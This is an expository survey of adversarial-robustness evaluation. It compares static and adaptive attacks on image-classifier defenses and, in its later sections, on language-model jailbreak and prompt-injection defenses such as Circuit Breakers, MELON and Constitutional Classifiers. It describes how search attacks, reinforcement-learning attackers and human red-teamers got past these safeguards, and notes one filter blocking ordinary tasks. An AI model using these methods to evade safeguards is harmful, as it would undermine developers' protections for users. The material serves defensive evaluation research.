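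Real feature extractors are nonlinear, and a flexible network's features can stay constant for changes of up to 8 and jump at 9. Then V(h, S) is zero, V(h, T) is large, and no suitable s exists. The bound is still valid, but the designer can't use the known attack to control it. The theorem therefore identifies a condition on the features but doesn't prove that robustness carries over to new attacks. Whether trained networks meet the condition is again a question for experiments.

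Li and colleagues made a fairly clean comparison of two ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary ℓ∞ training and one with variation regularization. Robust accuracy under the training attack was nearly equal, at 49.4% and 48.9%. Under the four non-ℓp attacks, the regularized model averaged 24.8%, compared with 19.1% for the ordinary model. As expected from the theory, steadier features helped against attacks that weren't in training. However, the regularized model's accuracy on clean images was 10.5 points lower.

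### Two defenses tested on a later suite

Variation regularization and an earlier method, *perceptual adversarial training*, also allow a partial test of forecasting over time. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2021) proposed the earlier method. During training, the attacker may change an image in any way that keeps it within a limited perceptual distance of the original, estimated from the hidden layers of a classifier. This one set of changes is meant to include much of what warps, color shifts and other attacks can do without making the image look very different.

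Both methods predate the 2023 suite, and their designers had tested them on the older attacks that Li and colleagues later used. If results on the older attacks predict results on the new suite, both methods should also do well on the new suite and rank in the same order. The table compares the two sets of results.

| Training | Mean over six older attacks (CIFAR-10) | UA2 (100 ImageNet classes) |
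|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 27.9% | 17.5% |
| Perceptual | 43.3% | 26.2% |
| Perceptual, with variation regularization | 47.8% | 29.5% |

The three methods rank in the same order in both columns. This would happen by chance one time in six, so it is encouraging but weak evidence that scores carry over. The combined method's lead over ℓ∞ training shrinks from about 20 points to 12, but the datasets differ and the ℓ∞-trained model in the CIFAR-10 column is a smaller network.

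The CIFAR-10 column also overstates how well perceptual training handles new attacks. PPGD and LPA limit the same kind of perceptual distance that the method trains on, so they are not really new to it, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The score also depends on which network measures that distance. The model that averaged 43.3% used a separate network, AlexNet, while a version that used its own hidden layers averaged 33.6%.

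ℓ∞ training is a weak comparison for the new suite, because ℓ2 training does better there. Kaufmann and colleagues give the best ℓp-trained model a UA2 of 22.6% in their main text and 25.0% in an appendix table. Perceptual training alone is therefore ahead by either 3.6 points or 1.2, and the combined method by 6.9 or 4.5. The combined method wins on either figure, but the evidence for perceptual training alone is thin if the appendix is right.

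The designers could also have known four of the suite's eight attacks, since JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor had 2019 versions. Elastic is adapted from StAdv, an attack on which both methods had already been tested. A lead of nine points on each of these four older attacks would produce the whole 4.5-point lead in the eight-attack average, even with no gain on Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope or Pixel.

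## What adaptive attacks did to image-classifier defenses

In the comparisons so far, every defense faced the same attacks, run in the same way. In three studies between 2017 and 2020, researchers instead worked out how each defense functioned and tailored attacks to it. They examined 32 defenses that other people had published and broke 30 of them at least partly.

### Three rounds of attacks

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, studied ten methods from seven papers for detecting adversarial examples. The designers believed that altered images differ from natural ones in some way that a detector can measure. Carlini and Wagner chose a loss function to suit each detector and broke all ten.

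*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, and none came with a proof. The paper's attacks broke six completely and one partly. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, kept roughly the accuracy their designers had claimed.

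In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defenses that illustrated different ideas and got past all of them. They reported every result, and twelve of the thirteen design teams replied and confirmed the findings.

By Tramèr and colleagues' count, the share of defenses whose designers had tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The defenses still kept failing, partly because designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense, without changing it to fit their own.

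Some of the mistakes were subtle. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected one of the thirteen defenses to survive. It checks the classifier's answer with a separate detector for each class, so an attacker has to fool the detector for whichever wrong class the classifier has picked. The designers' own attack didn't target that detector specifically. An attack that targeted it cut accuracy from 30% to 11%.

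*The Odds are Odd* proposed another of the thirteen defenses, a detector that caught several known attacks but was still weak. The detector adds random noise to an image many times and measures how the classifier's score for each class changes. It looks for two signs that existing attacks leave. Projected gradient descent makes the classifier abnormally confident in the wrong class. Attacks that search for the smallest successful change leave the image so close to the boundary between two classes that a little noise flips the answer. The paper reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks.

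Tramèr and colleagues avoided both signs by copying a real image. They picked an unaltered image x<sub>t</sub> from another class and searched, within the permitted changes, for an altered image x′ with the same class scores z:

$$\min_{x'}\;\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The classifier then gives the wrong label with ordinary confidence. The detector caught 17% of these images, and none once the attackers also averaged over the noise. Since it flags some natural images by mistake, it was then less likely to flag an altered image than a natural one.

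### How defenses mask their gradients

Most of the 2018 defenses failed because of gradient masking, which hides a weakness from the attacker's search without removing it. Athalye and colleagues use the term *obfuscated gradients* when the design of the defense makes this unavoidable, and they found three causes:

- *Shattered gradients.* The defense includes a step such as rounding, whose output stays constant and then jumps, so the gradient is zero or undefined.
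- *Stochastic gradients.* The defense changes the image or the network at random, so a gradient computed from one random draw can be wrong for the next.
- *Vanishing or exploding gradients.* The defense runs a network many times in a loop, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control as the attacker traces it back.

Each has a remedy. Suppose a defense passes the image through a rounding step p before the classifier f sees it. Rounding changes an image only slightly, so p(x) is close to x. The attacker runs the whole defense forward as usual, but computes the gradient as though the rounding did nothing:

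$$\nabla_x f(p(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=p(\hat x)}$$

The resulting gradient isn't exact, but over many steps it is good enough to find errors. Athalye and colleagues call the general method *Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation*. They used a version of it against thermometer encoding, which replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes 1111110000). The designers had combined this encoding with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new attack reduced accuracy to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

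Against defenses that use randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. One defense resized each image at random and padded it with zeros. Its designers thought an attack over many of these random patterns would be computationally impossible, and they measured 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. Averaging the gradient reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

### One defense from 50% to 0.16%

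The designers of k-Winners-Take-All masked the gradient on purpose. In each layer of their network, the k units with the largest outputs keep their values and the rest become zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The version with the best published results keeps the values of a tenth of the units in each layer. A tiny change to the image changes which units those are, which makes the network's output jump. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training added, under ℓ∞ changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale.

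They had tested the defense partly with attack images computed on a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest attack that doesn't use the defended network's gradients. Tramèr and colleagues point out that such images usually succeed less than half the time. A test that uses them will therefore rarely push any network's accuracy below 50%, so it can't refute a claim of 50% accuracy.

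They began with ordinary projected gradient descent, run for 400 steps instead of the designers' 40. The loss rose and fell erratically, and the search seemed to find errors only by chance. They then plotted the loss along a straight line away from an image. It stayed roughly flat, jumped to a new level, and stayed flat again. The gradient describes only the flat piece around the image and gives no information about the jumps.

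So they measured the slope over a wider area. For each image they drew 20,000 random perturbations δ, of about the size the attack allows, and averaged the gradients:

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)}\big[\nabla_x L(f(x+\delta),y)\big]$$

After 100 steps using these averages, accuracy was 0.16%. The same type of network with ordinary adversarial training keeps over 40% accuracy, so the defense had made adversarial training much less effective. Adversarial training depends on an attack that finds the model's errors during training, and masked gradients stop that attack too.

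### Better searches and new kinds of change

A later attack can beat a suite score in two ways. It may search the old perturbation set better, or it may use changes from outside that set. Let m<sub>S</sub> be the accuracy a tester measured under changes from a set S, and w<sub>S</sub> the true worst-case accuracy over the same set. Let w<sub>T</sub> be the true worst-case accuracy over a new set T, such as rotations. Then

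$$m_S-w_T=(m_S-w_S)+(w_S-w_T)$$

The first bracket is the error from a weak search, which can't be negative because a search can only undercount the classifier's errors. The second bracket is the effect of changing the family, which can be positive or negative.

For k-Winners-Take-All, the first bracket is at least 49.8 points, with no change of family. The noise-trained CIFAR-10 model's drop from 71% to about 9% under rotations and shifts belongs mainly to the second bracket. The 2018 and 2020 studies kept to the designers' chosen threat models, so they measured the first bracket. They are strong evidence that a defense can pass known attacks and still be weak against the kind of change it was built to resist. They don't test whether scores on warps and snow predict scores on another family.

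They do show how uninformative the original scores were. The table lists five of the 2020 defenses, all tested on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes of up to about 8.

| Defense | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes (many networks vote) | 57% | under 5% |
| Mixup inference (blends the input with other images) | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Detectors with adversarial training, used as a classifier | 55% | 37% |
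| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net (deletes and rebuilds pixels) with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

The original scores span less than 7 points, while the later ones span almost 44. Two defenses that had tied at 57% ended about 40 points apart. An engineer choosing among the five would have learned almost nothing from the published numbers. However, each team had run its own attacks at its own settings, so this comparison is harsher than it would have been if one fixed suite had been run carefully on all five.

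Most of the robustness that remained under adaptive attacks came from adversarial training. The network that Mixup inference was applied to already had 42.5% accuracy on its own, so the blending added little or nothing.

Some of the breaks needed hardly any adaptation. One defense trained several networks to disagree with each other about the wrong answers, and its designers reported 48.4% accuracy under very small ℓ∞ changes. They had tested it with many attacks, but three were close relatives of projected gradient descent, each run for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues cut accuracy to 26% by tripling the step size, to 10% by running 250 steps, and to 7% by repeating the attack three times. These adjustments removed about 41 of the 48 points without a different kind of attack. They then switched to an attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves toward the original, which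 brought accuracy to zero.

### Defenses that clean the image first

A defense that doesn't depend on any particular attack might hold up better against new ones. *Purification*, an attempt at such a defense, uses a generative model trained on natural images to replace each input with a similar but more natural image before classification. In principle it could remove warps or snow as well as pixel noise, because it doesn't require specifying the type of attack.

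Athalye and colleagues attacked two early purification defenses. One of them, PixelDefend, looks for the most probable image within a small distance of the input. Its designers measured 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with a classifier that had never trained on adversarial examples. They considered an attack on the whole system impractical because the gradient vanishes as it passes back through the purification loop. Athalye and colleagues computed gradients as though purification left the image unchanged, and accuracy fell to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no extra robustness.

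Defense-GAN replaces each handwritten digit with the closest one that its generative model can generate. Some of the digits it can generate are adversarial examples, so even a perfect version of the method would leave them unchanged. The actual version distorts them slightly, which makes some attacks fail, and the best attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

These results count against the idea that a defense is general because its designers had no particular attack in mind. Both defenses lost accuracy to small ℓp changes, which are the easiest case for purification because the original image is close by. But the results don't directly measure how well purification works against a new family of attacks.

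### What adversarial training lost

Adversarial training did much better. Mądry and colleagues measured 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in 2017, and Athalye and colleagues got 47% a year later with their own attacks. The related defense that also survived in 2018 had a reported accuracy of 16% against attacks limited to smaller changes to the image, and it kept 15%.

By 2021 many researchers had attacked the published model of Mądry and colleagues. On a public leaderboard of these attacks, the best was only 0.03 percentage points stronger than the next best, and that one was only 0.04 points stronger than the third. When many independent searches stop at nearly the same number, the true worst case is probably close to it. (It isn't certain, since the searches could all share a blind spot.)

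Adversarial training therefore mostly withstands better search methods, but not new families of attack, as the rotation result shows. An adversarially trained model's score reliably predicts its robustness to attackers who stay inside the perturbation set used in training. The 2018 and 2020 studies provide no evidence that the score is reliable for other attackers.

### AutoAttack and the rules that make it work

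Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic tool can replace an attack designed by hand for each defense. Still, a fixed set of attacks has been the standard test for years. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) describes a different leaderboard, which ranks image classifiers instead of attacks and scores them with AutoAttack. By 2021, the leaderboard held more than 120 evaluations.

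AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step sizes and use different loss functions. A third looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The last, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. All four search the same ℓp perturbation set, whereas ImageNet-UA runs one kind of search across eight families of perturbations. A good AutoAttack score is therefore unlikely to be due to a weak search. A good UA2 score is evidence of robustness to several kinds of perturbation, but leaves more doubt about whether a stronger search would have found more errors.

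Croce and colleagues accept a classifier only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradients are generally not zero, which excludes defenses that round their inputs.
- It contains no randomness, so the same image always gets the same answer.
- It doesn't run an optimization loop while classifying, as purification often does.

These rules closely match the three causes of obfuscated gradients. Going by Athalye and colleagues' descriptions, six of the seven 2018 defenses that relied on obfuscation would break at least one rule, and the seventh is a detector, not a classifier. The two defenses that held up would both be allowed. The rules therefore exclude in advance most of the defenses that a fixed set of attacks would overrate. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred reliable scores to accepting every defense.

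The rules don't catch everything. Croce and colleagues admitted a model by Xiao and colleagues that is apparently another copy of k-Winners-Take-All.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The designers' own tests | 52.4% |
| AutoAttack | 18.50% |
| Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one | 7.40% |
| Tramèr and colleagues' attack, on the copy with a reported 50.0% | 0.16% |

AutoAttack corrected most of the exaggeration in the model's robustness score, but the score it gave was still far above the true one. Croce and colleagues then added an automatic warning for when Square Attack beats the gradient-based attacks, a common symptom of gradient masking. In 2021 the model was the only one on the leaderboard with a warning.

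Four defenses were tested against both AutoAttack and the hand-built attacks of Tramèr and colleagues. In two of the four, the hand-built attack broke the defense completely while AutoAttack only partly succeeded. The sample is small, and all four defenses came from a study meant to find weak tests. On the leaderboard, some designers of strong models added their own attack to AutoAttack and got slightly lower scores. The gap seems to be small for ordinary adversarial training and sometimes very large for new kinds of defense, which are usually the ones people most need a forecast for.

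### AutoAttack in 2026

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compared AutoAttack with larger sets of attacks on 30 robust models. The researchers used 17 of the models to decide which attacks to include and how much computing to give each, then tested the result on the other 13, so they held out defenses rather than attacks.

On the 13 held-out models, AutoAttack was stronger than the new attack sets by an average of 0.2 points under ℓ∞ changes. Under ℓ2 changes it was weaker by an average of 1.5 points. The largest gap was 4.8 points, for a model with 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new set. These differences are much smaller than the collapses of 2018 and 2020. But the new attacks also follow gradients and weren't tailored to each model, so the comparison can't show what an adaptive attacker would achieve. Scionis and colleagues warn that their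 method doesn't faithfully test defenses with obfuscated gradients.

Their full results also show, though they don't discuss it, that AutoAttack overstates ℓ2 accuracy more for models trained against ℓ∞ attacks than for models trained against ℓ2 attacks. Compared with the larger set, it overstates ℓ2 accuracy by 1.4 points on average for the 22 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks. For the four of the 30 models trained against ℓ2 attacks alone, the two methods agree to within 0.1 points. Part of the difference comes from the ImageNet models, which all trained against ℓ∞ attacks, but the average overstatement is still 0.7 points for the twelve ℓ∞-trained models on CIFAR-10. A standard search may therefore be less thorough on changes that a model didn't train against. If so, a held-out suite needs more careful searching than a test on the training attack does.

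The same study can be used to test whether robustness under one norm predicts robustness under another, with much stronger searches than most earlier comparisons used. Scionis and colleagues measured each model's accuracy at every size of change, from zero up to the size that defeats all the models, and ranked the models by the area under that curve. The correlations below are calculated from their rankings of the 20 CIFAR-10 models. A value of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

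| Rankings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| ℓ1 and ℓ2 | 0.93 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 0.05 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | −0.01 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ0 (the number of pixels changed) | −0.36 |

The model that ranks first under ℓ∞ attacks ranks 16th under ℓ2 attacks. Much of this difference comes from training, since models trained against ℓ2 attacks do well under ℓ2 and badly under ℓ∞. Among the twelve models trained against ℓ∞ alone, the correlation between the two rankings rises to 0.46. This fits the earlier finding by Li and colleagues that, among models trained against the same norm, scores carried over fairly well to the other norm.

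Even within one norm, the ranking of models depends on how large a change the attacker may make to the image. Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to score 20 CIFAR-10 models at different ℓ2 limits, and 17 of them moved by at least five places.

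## What adaptive attacks did to language-model defenses

Designers of language-model defenses often test them on stored prompts that worked against earlier models. Some of these prompts are *jailbreaks*, which get a model to give its user harmful help that its developer trained it to refuse. Others are *prompt injections*, instructions that an attacker hides in an email, web page or other material that the model will read while working for someone else. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, so lower numbers are better for the defender.

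In this field, "static" usually means a stored set of prompts. "Adaptive" often covers any attack that revises its prompts based on the defended model's replies, whether or not the attacker has studied the defense. A ready-made search program built without knowledge of the defense is closer to the static snow attack on images.

Attacks on MELON, a prompt-injection defense, gained more from automated search than from knowledge of the defense. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request. If the model takes the same actions again, they probably came from injected text. In tests on Llama-3.3-70B, stored attack prompts succeeded 23% of the time. A search program succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of MELON and 95% with full knowledge of how it works.

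### Twelve defenses

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses. The original evaluations of most of these defenses found attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in the data it retrieves, had one of the largest increases in attack success. Its designers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model does office tasks with tools such as email and chat. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% with a stored attack and 96% with their adaptive search. The search succeeded less often, 71% of the time, against PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions in retrieved text. Some of PIGuard's resistance may come from blocking too much, because Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39%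 of ordinary tasks with the filter, down from 74% without it.

The AgentDojo results can also show whether success rates under a stored attack predict those under search. The table covers two of the four models tested.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stored attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, stored attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
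| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

Across all 32 pairings of a model with a defense (or with none), the stored attack's success rate predicts the search's with an R² of 0.39, calculated from the published rates. The stored attack gives some information about the ranking, since the search succeeded at least 82% of the time wherever the stored attack succeeded at least 20% of the time. But it is a poor forecast of how often the search will succeed, and it can't rank defenses against which it never succeeded. In the twelve pairings where the stored attack's success rate was 0%, the search succeeded between 47% and 89% of the time.

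The static test in this comparison used a single attack template, so the result is good evidence against testing on one stored attack but weaker evidence against testing on a diverse suite.

### Circuit Breakers

One of the twelve defenses, Circuit Breakers, had passed a much more diverse test. Most safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak gets around the refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues instead tried to disrupt the internal activity that produces a harmful answer. They reasoned that this activity doesn't depend on which attack caused it, so the designer only needs examples of harmful answers and doesn't have to anticipate the attacks.

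Let r(x) be the original model's internal activations on a text x, and r′(x) those of the model being trained. The training loss has the form

$$c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\cos\big(r(x_s),\,r'(x_s)\big)\Big)+c_r\,\big\|r(x_r)-r'(x_r)\big\|_2$$

where x<sub>s</sub> is a harmful text and x<sub>r</sub> a harmless one. The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore turns the activations for harmful text away from their old direction. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the term stops having an effect once the two are at right angles. The second term keeps the activations for harmless text where they were. The weights c<sub>s</sub> and c<sub>r</sub> change during training, so that early steps concentrate on the harmful text and later steps put more weight on preserving the rest.

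Zou and colleagues tested the method on harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. They used nine attacks, including manually written jailbreaks, gradient-based search, and direct changes to the model's internal activations. On Llama-3-8B, the average success rate over these attacks and the plain requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The most successful attack reached 9.6%. The researchers described the method as "attack-agnostic" and claimed that it generalized strongly to unseen attacks, at least in single-turn conversations.

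The suite did expose a weakness in an older approach. One gradient-based attack succeeded only 7.8% of the time against a version of Mistral-7B trained to resist it, but two other attacks succeeded 59.9% and 68.7% of the time. Circuit Breakers was slightly worse against the gradient-based attack, at 11.2%, but its average attack success rate was much lower, at 9.8% compared with 31.7% for the older approach. Testing with only the gradient-based attack would therefore have favored the model that was less robust on average.

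The test was not completely held out, because Zou and colleagues chose some training settings using stored attacks from HarmBench's validation set. They also found that when they trained the method on one category of harm and tested it on another, it was most robust if the two categories were similar.

A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate after a few simple changes to one of the attacks in the suite. Zou and colleagues had measured 9.6% for this type of attack, so almost all of the apparent robustness to it came from the original attack's weak search. The attack changes the numerical vectors that represent the words, which an ordinary user can't do, and Schwinn acknowledged that the result might not carry over to ordinary prompts.

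Nasr and colleagues then broke Circuit Breakers with ordinary text, reaching a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, and gave it the section of the Circuit Breakers paper that describes the method. They list Circuit Breakers among defenses trained on known attacks and conclude that such training doesn't generalize. That explanation fits the other defenses on their list better, because Circuit Breakers was trained mainly on harmful answers. Like the purification defenses for images, it failed to generalize even though it wasn't trained against any particular attack.

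If future attacks resemble past ones, so that all eleven attacks (the nine in the suite and these two later ones) are exchangeable, the chance that the two latest would also be the two strongest is 1 in 55. This figure exaggerates the surprise, since researchers rarely publish attacks that fail. But it doesn't account for the size of the change, from a worst case of 9.6% to 100%, which is much stronger evidence against the forecast than the order.

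### People found attacks that the search missed

An automated search is also an incomplete test. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and compared the results with those of their search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The search succeeded in 20 scenarios (69%), while at least one person succeeded in each of the 29. A designer who used this search as the final test would have missed successful attacks in nine scenarios.

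The comparison favors the humans because it counts a scenario as broken if any participant succeeded, while the search had only one run. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Several independent runs of the search would probably have done better than one.

The competition also shows that an imperfect defense can be useful. In one task on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% with MELON, so the average number of tries per success rose from about 9 to about 250. If the tries were independent, an attacker would still have a 98% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries. MELON may therefore stop a casual attacker, but a determined one will probably succeed. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which makes their later tries more likely to succeed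 than this calculation assumes.

Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on the attacker's computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much computation that would take. Breaking one may often take little, though. On AgentDojo, in scenarios where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defense.

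They also warn against comparing success rates across all twelve defenses, because the benchmarks and attacks differed. They left out systems that settle on a plan before reading any untrusted data, because their search would be bound to fail against these in most of the chosen scenarios, so the twelve are not a random sample of defenses. Such systems can handle only some kinds of task, but on those tasks they limit what an injected instruction can do, whatever its wording.

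### How large the gap is for prompt injection

Later tests found smaller gaps between static and adaptive results. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven prompt-injection defenses on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The most successful static attack on each defense had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. On Llama-3.1-8B the average gap was 11.5 percentage points. Static attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time.

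These numbers are not directly comparable, since He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they chose because the model was vulnerable on them. This selection makes the gap look larger than it would if both tests had used the same cases. Even ignoring the selection, a rate of 50% on 40 cases has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

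Search attacks succeeded at least 71% of the time against each of the same three defenses in the main results of Nasr and colleagues. The models and cases differ, so this doesn't show which search was stronger, but it shows that "adaptive" isn't a fixed standard. A report that a defense survived adaptive attacks is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the attackers tried.

He et al. think most of these defenses fail because they check whether text looks like an injection, and an attacker can always reword it. Their defense, RETA, trains the model to check whether its next action serves the user's request. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against it. This is promising, but the designers ran the test themselves, and many earlier defenses also did well in their designers' tests.

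Google found a larger gap in its own model. It trained Gemini 2.5 on injections that had succeeded against earlier versions, then tested it on 1,799 prompts tuned to attack Gemini 2.0 (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*). The prompts involved five tools that weren't in the training. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5.

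They also ran three attack methods directly against the new model. The table gives success rates for stealing a passport number in two situations. Google had included the email tool in the training but kept the calendar tool out.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
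| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

In both situations the average over the three methods fell by about 47 points, so the training clearly helped, even with a tool it hadn't covered. But an attacker can choose TAP, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the injection, and against the calendar tool TAP succeeded almost as often as before. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that without these tests they would have overestimated the model's robustness. All three methods had also helped generate the training data, so the results say nothing about a new method. (They tested the model alone, without the other safeguards that Google puts around it.)

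An attack tuned on the defended model isn't always stronger than one tuned on the undefended model. Shi and colleagues tried three attack methods against eight defenses for Gemini 2.0, and in 8 of the 24 combinations, the prompts tuned on the undefended model worked better. They suspect the cause is something like gradient masking. A careful test should therefore include both kinds of attack.

One simple defense did well even against adaptive attacks. A warning not to reveal private information, placed after the retrieved text, reduced TAP's success rate on the calendar task to 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% for Gemini 2.5. The warning suits this test especially well because every attack in it tries to steal private information with a single action. Shi and colleagues expect it to work less well against more complex attacks, and it could stop users from sharing their own information when they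 want to.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The strongest case that a defense can hold up outside its designers' synthetic tests comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used separate filters for Claude's inputs and outputs. They trained both on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. They were mainly concerned with *universal jailbreaks*, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field such as chemical weapons.

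They tested two different versions of the system:

| | Prototype | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Test | People looking for universal jailbreaks | Synthetic jailbreak prompts |
| Size | Over 3,000 estimated hours | 5,681 held-out attempts |
| Result | No report answered all ten questions, even at half the detail of an unguarded model | Success rate fell from 86% to under 5% |
| Effect on ordinary users | Refused about 44% of traffic | Refused 0.38 percentage points more traffic than before |

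Both results are good, but neither confirms the other. The prototype that people attacked was too strict to deploy, and the deployable version was tested only on synthetic prompts. Sharma and colleagues also tuned the filters' thresholds on their dataset of jailbreak attempts, so the synthetic test may not have been fully held out.

Sharma and colleagues tried to connect the two tests by replaying a sample of the participants' prompts. The success rate was about 14% with safety training alone, 0.5% with the prototype's filters, and lower still with the improved method. But this is a static test of the improved version, because the participants wrote their prompts to attack the prototype. Sharma and colleagues note that the results may therefore not be representative.

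In the synthetic test, no single way of disguising a request got answers to all ten questions, which suggested that the filters would stop universal jailbreaks. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system with eight levels. The Decoder reported that within six days one participant had passed all eight, after about 3,700 hours of collective effort. No one had found a universal jailbreak by then, but one participant eventually did.

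In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found more weaknesses in the two-filter design. For example, an answer can look harmless to a filter that doesn't have access to the question. They replaced the two filters with one that reads the whole exchange, then developed a two-stage version that uses less compute, in which a small filter passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. They paid people to attack each system and counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got useful answers to more than five of eight questions.

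| System | Queries by human attackers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The newer systems had less than half the old one's rate of vulnerabilities, but the counts are small. Even if the first two systems were equally vulnerable and each query had the same chance of success, there would be about a 25% chance that two or fewer of their 15 vulnerabilities would be found in the second. The time needed also suggests that the second system was harder to attack. Four attacks got the old system to answer all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model, and they took 27 hours each on average. Only one attack did this on the second system, and it took 100 hours.

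In the paid program, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system. According to a footnote, experts outside the program did find some, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A human challenge, like an automated search, therefore tests a defense against only some of the possible attackers.

The final version added a check on the model's internal activations and survived more than 1,700 hours of attack without a universal jailbreak. If discoveries occur at a constant rate per hour, zero in 1,700 hours gives a 95% upper bound of

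$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1{,}700}\approx\frac{1}{570}$$

or one discovery every 570 hours. This doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak within a month for a team of four people working full time. It also assumes that later attackers have the same skills and tools as those in the test, which turned out to be false for the two-stage system.

Even so, these defenses didn't fail as completely as Circuit Breakers did. Attackers have needed many hours and thousands of queries to break them. The final version refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The synthetic test correctly predicted that the filters would make attacks much harder, but it couldn't establish that they would stop the best attackers.

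### Static and search-based tests of newer models

Stored disguises almost never work on newer Claude models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three of them on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
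| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| A single persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The fixed disguises and the other two attacks all ranked Fable 5 ahead of Opus 4.8, but the disguises' success rates were at least 50 times lower than TAP's. Franco calls TAP adaptive because it responds to refusals. But TAP is a published, general-purpose method that nobody had tailored to these models, so a dedicated attacker might do better.

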